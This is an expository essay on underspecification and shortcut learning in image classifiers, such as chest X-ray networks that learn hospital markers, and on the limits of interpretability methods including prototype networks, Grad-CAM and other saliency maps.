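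| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict which copy would score best on corrupted ones, because its correlations with the ImageNet-C scores did not differ significantly from zero. The copies' predictions also differed more often than their average scores suggest. Two ResNets gave different answers on 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

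But pixelation lowered the average ResNet's accuracy by 56 percentage points, and a typical copy was within two or three points of that average. Most of the drop is therefore common to all 50 copies, whatever their seed. This doesn't show that the data forced the common part, because if colour is easier to learn than shape, every seed may lead to the background rule even though the shape rule fits just as well. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because retraining with new seeds finds only some of the models that the procedure could return. The method therefore provides good evidence of underspecification when seeds disagree, but only poor evidence against it when they agree.

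They repeated the exercise with medical images, using ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random starting point for fine-tuning. The networks performed alike on the camera types used in training, but their accuracy varied more on a type not used in training. Two of them were similarly calibrated on the training cameras but clearly differed in calibration on the new one. The new-camera test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but this difference in sample size would not readily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

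The evidence from ten skin-condition networks is weaker. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but when D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types against chance, only one result was significant (p = 0.03). A simple correction for four comparisons would raise that to 0.12. The researchers present this result as exploratory, which seems right.

### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

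In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) or Indiana University's network (1.0%). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

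A network trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The combined score can exceed both because it includes many pairs of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank those pairs. A model that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. At Indiana, where neither hospital's practices could help, the network scored 0.815.

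A second network identified the source of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH with more than 99.9% accuracy. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, and its style differs between hospitals. Covering the token would not have hidden the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

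A network could recognise the hospital without using it to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues varied how well the hospital predicted the disease. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the gap between the two hospitals' rates varied. When the rate was 5% at both, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score on new images from the same hospitals, which is the usual test, rose to 0.899, while its score at Indiana fell to 0.641.

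This is stronger evidence than a simple drop in performance at a new hospital, which could have many causes. However, Indiana supplied only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the external figures are imprecise. The comparison between hospitals also doesn't separate differences in patients from differences in labelling. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that their software for reading Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia more liberally than the other two sites did.

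Training and testing at one hospital would not necessarily remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

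### How researchers traced the COVID-19 shortcut

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease from chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays, collected mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. They also assembled a second dataset, which they expected to be cleaner, from one Spanish region.

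Networks trained on either dataset did almost perfectly on new images from that dataset and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Chance is 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their apparent advantage over chance. Simpler networks also did much worse on the other dataset. The gap remained when the only positive test images were ones in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because the label meant different things in the two datasets.

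To find the cues the classifiers used, the researchers examined saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often also highlighted the left-right markers, the image corners or the shoulders. They then trained a pair of generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and vice versa. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also frequently added or removed markers. The original classifiers usually classified the altered images as the opposite class.

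Saliency maps and generated images only suggest which cues a network uses, so DeGrave and colleagues finally edited real X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's score for COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's score fell but stayed above 98%. The marker swap had a significantly larger effect in both directions than swaps of 1,000 random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, also raised the score. These edits show, without relying on saliency maps, that the marker and the shoulders affect the output, but a few edited images don't show how often each cue determines it.

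A good score at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had never seen. If either feature is related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospital, a network could rely on it and still do well on the external test. The researchers infer from the size of the drop in performance, and from the existence of shortcuts that carry over, that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They did not measure the share directly.

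*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested datasets with networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. If such a network can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, other networks can learn that shortcut too. The study found usable differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave and colleagues had taken their Spanish positive images from one of those three and paired them with negatives from another collection. The two findings are compatible because pairing images from different collections can create a shortcut that neither collection contains.

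### When nobody knows the right cue

In the metal token example, everyone could agree that the network had used the wrong cue, but some networks succeed at tasks for which no person can name the right cue. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) reports that networks trained on photographs of the back of the eye could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs reliably revealed a person's sex.

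The engineer can still compare these answers with patients' records and try the network on other cameras and in other countries. But the engineer can't run a contrastive test, because that requires a named cue to edit. If the network still performed well everywhere, it would be hard to call the unknown cue a shortcut, but also hard to say when it might fail.

Race is a more troubling case, because few people want a medical network to use it. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, which radiologists cannot do. Obvious explanations did not account for this result; body-mass index alone, for instance, gave an AUC of only 0.55. The networks did well even on images so heavily filtered that people could no longer recognise them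 as X-rays. A network trained to detect disease could therefore use race as a shortcut, and radiologists would not notice by looking at the image.

Other useful patterns are invisible to people. Madry's example is a photograph of a pig with a tiny, carefully calculated change to its pixels. It looks the same to a person, but a network that had recognised the pig now classifies it as an airliner with even higher confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Madry co-wrote, argues that such changes manipulate patterns that really do predict the class, rather than exposing a glitch in the network.

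"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that started with a trained network and a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers picked a new class at random for each photograph, changed its pixels imperceptibly until the network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a fresh network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It got about 63% right, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong class, so relying on it would have hurt the test score, and the network still got about 44%. The network must have learned patterns from the invisible changes that also help classify ordinary photographs.

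An audience member at Madry's talk asked how anyone knows that a correlation is spurious, since every example seemed to depend on a person's disapproval. Madry later returned to the question and argued that a classification task has several valid solutions, and that nothing in ordinary training favours the one humans use.

This goes a little too far for systems used in cars or clinics. Even without a definition of "pig", engineers can require that an invisible change to the image not alter the network's answer, because they know the animal hasn't changed. That requirement is enough to reject the network's behaviour on the altered pig image, though it doesn't specify which patterns the network should have used. When a network predicts a person's sex from a retinal image, engineers lack even such a requirement, because they don't know which changes to the image should leave the answer the same.

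### Whether more data and larger models solve it

The BiT results suggest that scale reduces underspecification only partly. BiT scored 56% on pixelated pictures, where ResNet-50 scored 20%, and two fine-tuned copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 51% for two ResNet-50s. But the BiT copies differed more on the contrast test than the ResNets did. The BiT copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so fine-tuning alone was enough to make them behave differently.

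Madry reports a similarly mixed result for backgrounds. His group cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. For more than 87% of the objects, they found a background that made the network misclassify the object. One picture of a man holding up something, presumably his catch, made the network label 43% of the objects pasted onto it "fish". More accurate networks got more of their information from backgrounds but made fewer errors when the backgrounds were misleading. Shuffling the backgrounds during training reduced the networks' reliance on them but also somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy.

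Teney and colleagues argue that scale alone cannot supply the missing knowledge, since examples from one distribution do not show which correlations will hold in another. Their method trains several networks on the same data and penalises any two whose outputs respond to the same small changes in the input. On a task of answering questions about pictures, three of these networks gave identical answers to most of the training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the image. The argument is sound for data in which the same cues always appear together, but a very large collection from the internet will contain some camels on grass, which count against any rule that identifies camels by their background.

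Extra pictures therefore help when they separate the cues. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that adding data does not necessarily help against shortcuts in chest X-rays, whereas less biased and more accurately annotated data can. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek likewise says that changing the architecture of his team's networks had little effect, while changing the data had a sizeable one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which helps separate signs of the disease from signs of the hospital, just as photographing camels on grass helps separate the animal from its usual background.

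Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have seen far more varied pictures than any hospital network, and they still take shortcuts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed leading models of the time pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count. The models averaged about 17% accuracy, often giving the number that was right for the usual version. In ordinary pictures, remembering the number of stripes gives the same answer as counting them. Newer models may well do better on these pictures, but a higher score would not show that they count.

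In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) automate the stratified test for street scenes and other images. They use CLIP to tag each person in a dataset with properties such as age, clothing colour and how much of the body is hidden, then search for combinations of these properties on which the network makes unusually many errors. They report such weak groups in several publicly available pretrained models. A weak group does not always result from a shortcut, since a person behind a parked van is harder to see.

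CLIP also mistags people, especially in dark or crowded scenes, so Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for its errors. Suppose the network misses 30% of the people whom CLIP tags as wheelchair users and 10% of everyone else, and that 80% of the tagged people and 5% of the others really use wheelchairs. If CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's, the true miss rate for wheelchair users is about 35%. But the two often fail on the same dim, distant figures, and the researchers found that the assumption does not always hold. The search also covers only properties listed in advance, so it could miss a network's reliance on an unlisted cue, like the one in the retina.

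## Whether a task that cannot be specified can be explained

An engineer who understood how the pedestrian classifier reaches all of its answers would not need a list of properties to search, because she would already know every cue it uses. But there is a simple argument that nobody can have this kind of understanding for a perceptual task:

1. A short, complete and faithful explanation of an accurate recogniser would amount to a short rule for the task.
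2. Perceptual categories such as "pedestrian" have no short rule.
3. So an accurate recogniser of pedestrians has no short, complete and faithful explanation.

The argument for the first premise starts from a hypothetical page that explains the classifier completely. Anyone with the page could work out the classifier's answer to any picture, so the page could replace the classifier. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, the page is a short rule for recognising pedestrians that is also right 99% of the time. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) likewise observes that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original.

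For the argument to work, the second premise must also include the claim that no short rule comes close to a good network's accuracy. Statues and reflections show that no rule can settle every case, but the classifier gets some of those cases wrong too, so a one-page explanation of the classifier doesn't have to settle them.

The argument also needs a restriction on what counts as a rule. The rule "It answers 'pedestrian' when the picture shows a pedestrian" is short and, for an accurate classifier, nearly always true. But only a reader who can already recognise pedestrians can use it, and it fails on exactly the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Several attempts to escape the argument also rely on the reader's own perception, in less obvious ways, and somebody then has to check that the network responds to the same thing the reader sees.

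The argument rules out only an explanation that is short, complete and faithful all at once. A network's weights are complete and faithful but far too long. "It relies on legs" is short and may be faithful, but it doesn't determine how the network classifies most pictures. The argument also applies only to accurate recognisers. A network that tells camels from cows by the ground beneath them might have quite a short explanation, because its rule is simpler than the one people wanted. This helps engineers, who most want to catch networks of this kind.

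### Whether trained networks have short descriptions

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) defend a claim close to the second premise. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights, and nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that, so far, people have meaningfully understood only what they could describe compactly. This raises the question of how far anyone can compress a trained network.

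Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position. People have long tried to distil Go into instruction books, but any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the knowledge it needs comes from a world full of arbitrary detail. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network has to learn them from examples and store them.

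By their account, compression methods could not easily reduce a network trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and a reader would understand those no better than the original weights. Researchers had not managed to translate even networks that recognise handwritten digits, a much easier task, into a form people could read.

This is decent evidence that a short description is hard to find, but it can't show that none exists. The compression methods of 2019 searched for smaller networks, but an explanation can also be shortened by using concepts the reader already has. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, or that someone may prove it impossible.

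One vision network did yield a compact account. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how two researchers trained a convolutional network to judge the relative depth of objects from pairs of images, one for each eye, then traced the strength and sign of its weights. The network worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the two images, though the researchers might have expected it to look for true ones. However, geometry determines which of two objects is nearer, whatever anyone calls them. Judging depth is therefore more like modular addition than like recognizing a "pedestrian", and the result is only weak evidence against the second premise.

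Lillicrap and Kording recommend explaining the training instead, since the architecture, the loss and the learning rule all fit into a few equations. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses the same approach and raises the awkward question of whether a description of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet. A second difficulty is that D'Amour and colleagues' ResNets often disagreed despite sharing one training recipe and one dataset. If one of two pedestrian classifiers trained the same way detects the woman with the bicycle and the other misses her, their shared recipe cannot explain the difference.

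In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important to a network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and suitable tools. In its weak form, they could understand most of what is important. Both forms would be false if networks depended heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody can translate into human terms. They give no argument that the conjecture is true, and they leave open how to define the class of systems it covers. They present it as an assumption that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have to make.

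Still, the conjecture points to a gap in the second premise. A rule that is impractically long in today's vocabulary might be short in a richer one. Radiologists can say "ground-glass opacity" where a layperson would need a paragraph. But medical students learn that term largely by looking at X-rays and scans, so it works as a short description only for people with that training.

### Explaining less than everything

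People rarely ask each other for complete explanations. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) recalls a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which an empire's mapmakers draw a map as large as the empire, and later generations find it useless. A complete explanation of a network would be useless in the same way.

Rudin thinks that partial explanations of opaque models are a poor substitute for interpretable models. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This seems right when nobody knows which cases make up the 10%. But an engineer who knows that an explanation holds for people walking upright in daylight can rely on it in those conditions and ignore it at dusk.

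Her other objection is harder to answer. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could reproduce many of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. The camel example raises the same problem. If a network classifies images only by the ground, the explanation that it uses the animal's shape fits every output until someone tests it on a picture of a camel on grass.

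Another way to ask for less is to ask why the network gave one output rather than another in a single decision. *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) takes this idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In his theory, an explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than the other members of X?", where X is a set of alternatives that includes P. A relevance relation determines what kind of reason the questioner will accept, such as a cause or a purpose.

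Suppose a network labels the woman "bicycle". It might have chosen "bicycle" over "vehicle" because the object is narrow. Pedestrians are narrow too, so that can't explain why it chose "bicycle" over "pedestrian", and the reason there may be the wheels. Both explanations could be true of this picture without showing how the network would label a wheelchair.

Naik and Turán suggest that engineers who can't specify the task could specify the explanation instead. The user describes what would count as an explanation, and the designer builds a method that produces such explanations or shows that no method can. In one of their examples, a network classifies molecules, and the explanation is a small group of connected atoms that carries much of the information about the output. This works in chemistry because chemists already recognise such groups. For images, something must first turn pixels into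 parts that people can name. Another risk is that users may choose a kind of explanation that sounds right whether or not it is faithful.

### A network that compares birds with examples

Rudin instead concludes from the first premise that if a perfectly faithful explanation would be a model in its own right, engineers should build that model and skip the opaque one. She denies that this generally reduces accuracy, though her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful measurements. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, for instance, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. She grants that deep learning has major advantages in vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but thinks designers can still build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

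Her group's attempt, described in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It learns to identify 200 species of bird by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, much as a birdwatcher might point out that a bird's head looks like the one in the field guide.

A 224 × 224 photograph first passes through ordinary convolutional layers, which return a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers representing a patch of the picture. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity score:

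log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. A smaller distance gives a higher score. The network keeps the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the picture.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. For each species, the last layer computes a weighted sum of all 2,000 scores, and softmax turns these totals into the final scores. The weights start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for other species' prototypes, so the clay-coloured sparrow's total initially gains 3.954 from the first score and loses about 0.72 from the second.

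Training has three stages, which engineers can repeat, and requires no labels for parts such as heads or wings. First, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. The loss combines cross-entropy with terms that pull some patch of each picture towards a prototype of the right species and push all its patches away from prototypes of the wrong ones. The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that a person can see what it stands for. The last stage refits the final weights.

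Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy is comparable to that of a similar network without prototypes. The scores it shows also determine its answer, which isn't true of most explanations produced afterwards. But ProtoPNet supplies examples rather than the short rule that the pessimistic argument excludes, and it leaves the reader to see the resemblance. The network's own measure of resemblance is the distance between two lists of numbers produced by convolutional layers that nobody has explained.

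In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether image parts that are similar to the network also look similar to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the same birds and chose photographs in which the network sensibly matched a head to a prototype of a head. They then altered small areas of each photograph, changing each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity score than before. The network still identified the species correctly, so a user could not have detected the mismatch from its answer.

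That experiment required an adversary who could calculate the noise, but their second required only careless data collection. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEGs and left the images of the other 100 unchanged. The networks matched parts of compressed test images to prototypes in ways that looked reasonable. On the uncompressed originals, which people can barely tell apart from the compressed versions, similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell. The compression artefacts had become a shortcut, like the hospital markers in the chest X-rays. An explanation that displayed two matching heads would not have revealed this.

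Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate both effects with selected examples, so their paper is better evidence that the mismatch can happen than of how often it does. They say they don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

The highlighted regions have a problem too. ProtoPNet marks the matching part by stretching its 7 × 7 grid over the photograph, as if each cell described only the square beneath it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this is misleading, because each cell in existing networks of this type draws on the entire image. They restrict how much of the image can influence each cell and map the result back to pixels more carefully.

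Other repairs address the prototypes themselves. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that prototypes tend to repeat one another, and obtained more distinct parts by clustering the representations of large pretrained vision models. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users help split prototypes that mix several things. On artificial birds, the method split one such prototype into "a red wing with a leg" and "a leg only". This is an improvement, though a person might have divided it differently.

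Researchers now routinely test for the mismatch. The benchmark in *ProtoQuant* (2026), for example, changes only pixels outside the highlighted region, then measures whether the region moves and how far the similarity score falls. But according to *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), it is still an open problem that part-prototype networks store their prototypes as lists of numbers, with no image of the part that a person could check. The paper makes the same criticism of the named concepts in concept bottleneck models.

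### Names that nothing ties to the world

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes the point about names much further in his essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. The essay begins with a textbook diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The mathematics doesn't use the words in the diagram, even though the diagram looks highly interpretable. The same structure could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep, and the model would compute the same results if random strings replaced all the labels.

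Wentworth concludes that the labels make the diagram look more interpretable than it is. He takes interpretability to be the work of connecting quantities inside a model to things in the world. Someone who finds a variable called "tree" has to check that it tracks trees, just as someone studying a network has to check a unit that seems to respond to them. He sees an advantage in neural networks, because their units have no labels that could lead people to assume the checking is done.

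Replies to Wentworth's essay accept part of this but dispute the title. According to one, a probabilistic model that needs five parameters for a problem is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, whether or not the parameters are labeled, but nobody could interpret either if they needed a trillion and a quadrillion. A related reply is that nobody would write a billion labels, so a network of named variables large enough to be interesting would also be a black box.

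Another reply is that a probabilistic model reaches its answers through a known inference procedure, whereas a neural network could be carrying out almost any computation. Discovering that a network performed this kind of inference would be a great advance, and with a probabilistic model we know it from the start. Wentworth partly accepts this argument.

A more ambitious reply is that people can interpret some large, useful programs, such as the software Pixar uses to render films. This example works less well for perception, because rendering software computes pixels from a description of a scene that already includes where the person stands. A recogniser has to find the person from the pixels, and nobody has the rules for doing that.

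Wentworth is right that a label proves nothing until somebody tests it. His title goes too far, because knowing how the parts of a model interact has some value even before anyone knows what they represent. For the pedestrian classifier, though, most of the difficulty is the missing connection between pixels and words (the grounding problem again), and renaming variables does not supply it.

### What "gavagai" refers to

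Testing a label may not establish what it means either. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean the rabbit, but pointing at the rabbit doesn't rule out its ears, whiskers or position. Philosophers call this the inscrutability of reference, and Demichelis argues that a network in training faces the same problem. If every wolf in the training pictures stands in snow, the network may attach "wolf" to the snow.

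The problem so far is underspecification in philosophical language, and a labelled picture of a wolf on grass would settle it. Quine's own puzzle is harder because some of his alternatives, such as "undetached rabbit part", are present whenever a rabbit is, so no picture can separate the two readings. This doesn't affect a classifier's accuracy, since both readings always give the same answer. But the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to name what a unit inside the network responds to, because two names could pass every test equally well. An engineer can accept this if the names also lead to the same predictions.

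Demichelis then extends the argument using Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people learn words by using them in particular situations. On this view, no rule fully determines how to apply a word, because any such rule would need another rule for applying it. Engineers turned to deep learning because they could not list the rules. Demichelis therefore thinks that asking why a system calls one thing a cat and another a dog "seems doomed to failure", and that people can hope only for partial interpretations.

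The modest conclusion is reasonable, but the argument for it confuses two meanings of "no rule". It may well be true that nobody can state a rule for the word "cat", but the trained network still has a definite procedure, because its weights fix an output for every picture. Engineers can inspect and alter every step of that procedure, which Quine's linguist could not do with the speaker. The question of whether snow raised the "wolf" score in a given photograph therefore has an answer, even if the meaning of "wolf" is as loose as Wittgenstein believed.

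### Why an incomplete goal creates the demand

People most want explanations for tasks that lack specifications, even though these tasks may resist complete explanation. Two influential papers offer reasons for this. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton argues that the demand for interpretability arises when what training and testing measure, usually accuracy on held-out data, differs from what people care about once the system is in use. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argue that it arises from an incomplete formulation of the problem. Part of the goal is missing from the objective, so optimising or scoring against that objective cannot ensure that the system meets it.

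Users have little reason to ask how a sorting routine works, because a program can check its output. No such check exists for the pedestrian classifier on a new street, so looking at how it reaches its answers is one of the few ways to find out whether it does what people meant.

The missing specification therefore both creates the demand for an explanation and limits how fully it can be met. The two arguments would conflict only if people needed a complete explanation, and often they don't. A full description of how Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network grades cloudy lungs might be impossibly long, but a hospital considering the network would learn a great deal from being told that the score depends partly on where the X-ray was taken. Nobody needs a definition of pneumonia to see that this is a fault. The information is useful because it concerns a requirement people can state, even though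 they can't state the whole task.

Which explanation is useful depends on what the objective left out. According to Naik and Turán, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed scoring many explanation methods on many real tasks and looking for hidden factors behind the results, such as whether a task calls for a local or a global explanation. A doctor deciding about one patient and a regulator deciding about a product need to know different things, so the same method could serve one well and the other badly.

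The limit is most serious for faults that nobody has thought of. An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the hospital marker can ask about that cue, and the answer can be short. But asking whether the network uses any improper cue at all means asking about everything it does. Partial explanations can still reveal unexpected cues, as when DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps highlighted the patients' shoulders, but ruling out other such cues would have required the complete explanation.

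## Saliency maps and the claim that part of an image mattered

DeGrave and colleagues noticed the shoulder cue in saliency maps. These maps usually show importance scores as a coloured overlay, with the warmest colours on the parts that "mattered". "Mattered" can mean that a small change to a part would alter the model's score, that removing the part would alter it, or that the part receives a share when the score is divided among all the parts.

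The three meanings can give different answers for the same picture. Suppose the pedestrian classifier outputs 1 if it detects a head or a pair of legs, and 0 otherwise. In a picture that shows both, covering either one alone leaves the output at 1. By the removal standard, neither mattered, although the classifier used nothing else.

### Small changes

The simplest map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

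E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the picture and S(x) is the score. For our classifier this is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in the picture. A computer gets all of them by running the network once and then passing derivatives back through its layers.

Gradient maps tend to look like speckled noise, and two popular variants clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero whenever the derivatives pass back through a ReLU, the function that turns negative sums into zero. Its maps look much sharper, but they no longer contain the gradient of the score, so their values are harder to interpret.

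A gradient can also miss something that plainly affects the score. Take a model with a single input x, the brightness of one patch, and the score

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The score is 0 for a black patch (x = 0), rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there however bright the patch gets. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slightly brighter or darker patch would get the same score. In this case, which researchers call saturation, the map would leave the patch blank even though blacking it out would take the score from 1 to 0.

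### Removal

Occlusion measures removal directly. An engineer covers one region of the picture, runs the network again and records the drop in the score:

drop(R) = S(x) − S(x with region R covered)

Occlusion covers each 16 × 16 square of our picture in turn, which takes 196 extra runs and produces a coarse map. It doesn't require access to the weights. Covering the patch of brightness 2 with black lowers the output by 1, so occlusion detects an effect that the gradient missed. But it fails on the head-or-legs classifier because it covers only one region at a time.

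RISE, a method from 2018, hides many parts at once. It makes a small grid of random zeros and ones, stretches the grid to the size of the picture with soft edges, and multiplies the picture by this mask so that only some of it remains visible. After thousands of masks, the importance of pixel p is

(1 / Nq) × Σ S(x ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(p)

Here N is the number of masks, q is the average fraction of the picture left visible, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and Mᵢ(p) is the value of mask i at p. The result is roughly the average score among the masks that left p visible. If each mask has a 50% chance of showing the head and an independent 50% chance of showing the legs, the head-or-legs classifier averages 1 over the masks that show the head and 0.75 over the masks that show a given patch of pavement. RISE therefore gives the head and the legs more importance than the pavement.

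Every removal method must replace what it removes with something. A black square is the easiest choice, but few training pictures contain black squares, so the square itself may cause some of the drop in the network's score. Blurring the region or filling it with pixels from another photograph avoids the hard edges and can give a different map.

### Grad-CAM

Many of the smooth heatmaps in medical papers come from Grad-CAM, which works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For a 224 × 224 picture, that layer typically returns a stack of 7 × 7 grids. Write Aᵏ for grid number k. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of Aᵏ and averages these gradients into one weight per grid:

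αₖ = average over cells of ∂S/∂Aᵏ

The importance of a cell is then max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the value of grid k at that cell and αₖ is the grid's weight. If two grids have weights 0.5 and −0.25, a cell with activations 4 and 2 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a cell with activations 1 and 6 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which becomes 0. The last step stretches the 7 × 7 result over the photograph, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

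In some networks, including the ResNets, only averaging and one linear layer come between these grids and the score. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative cells, the cells add up to the score, apart from a constant. A Grad-CAM map for these networks is therefore close to a division of the score among its cells, but maps for other networks can't be read this way.

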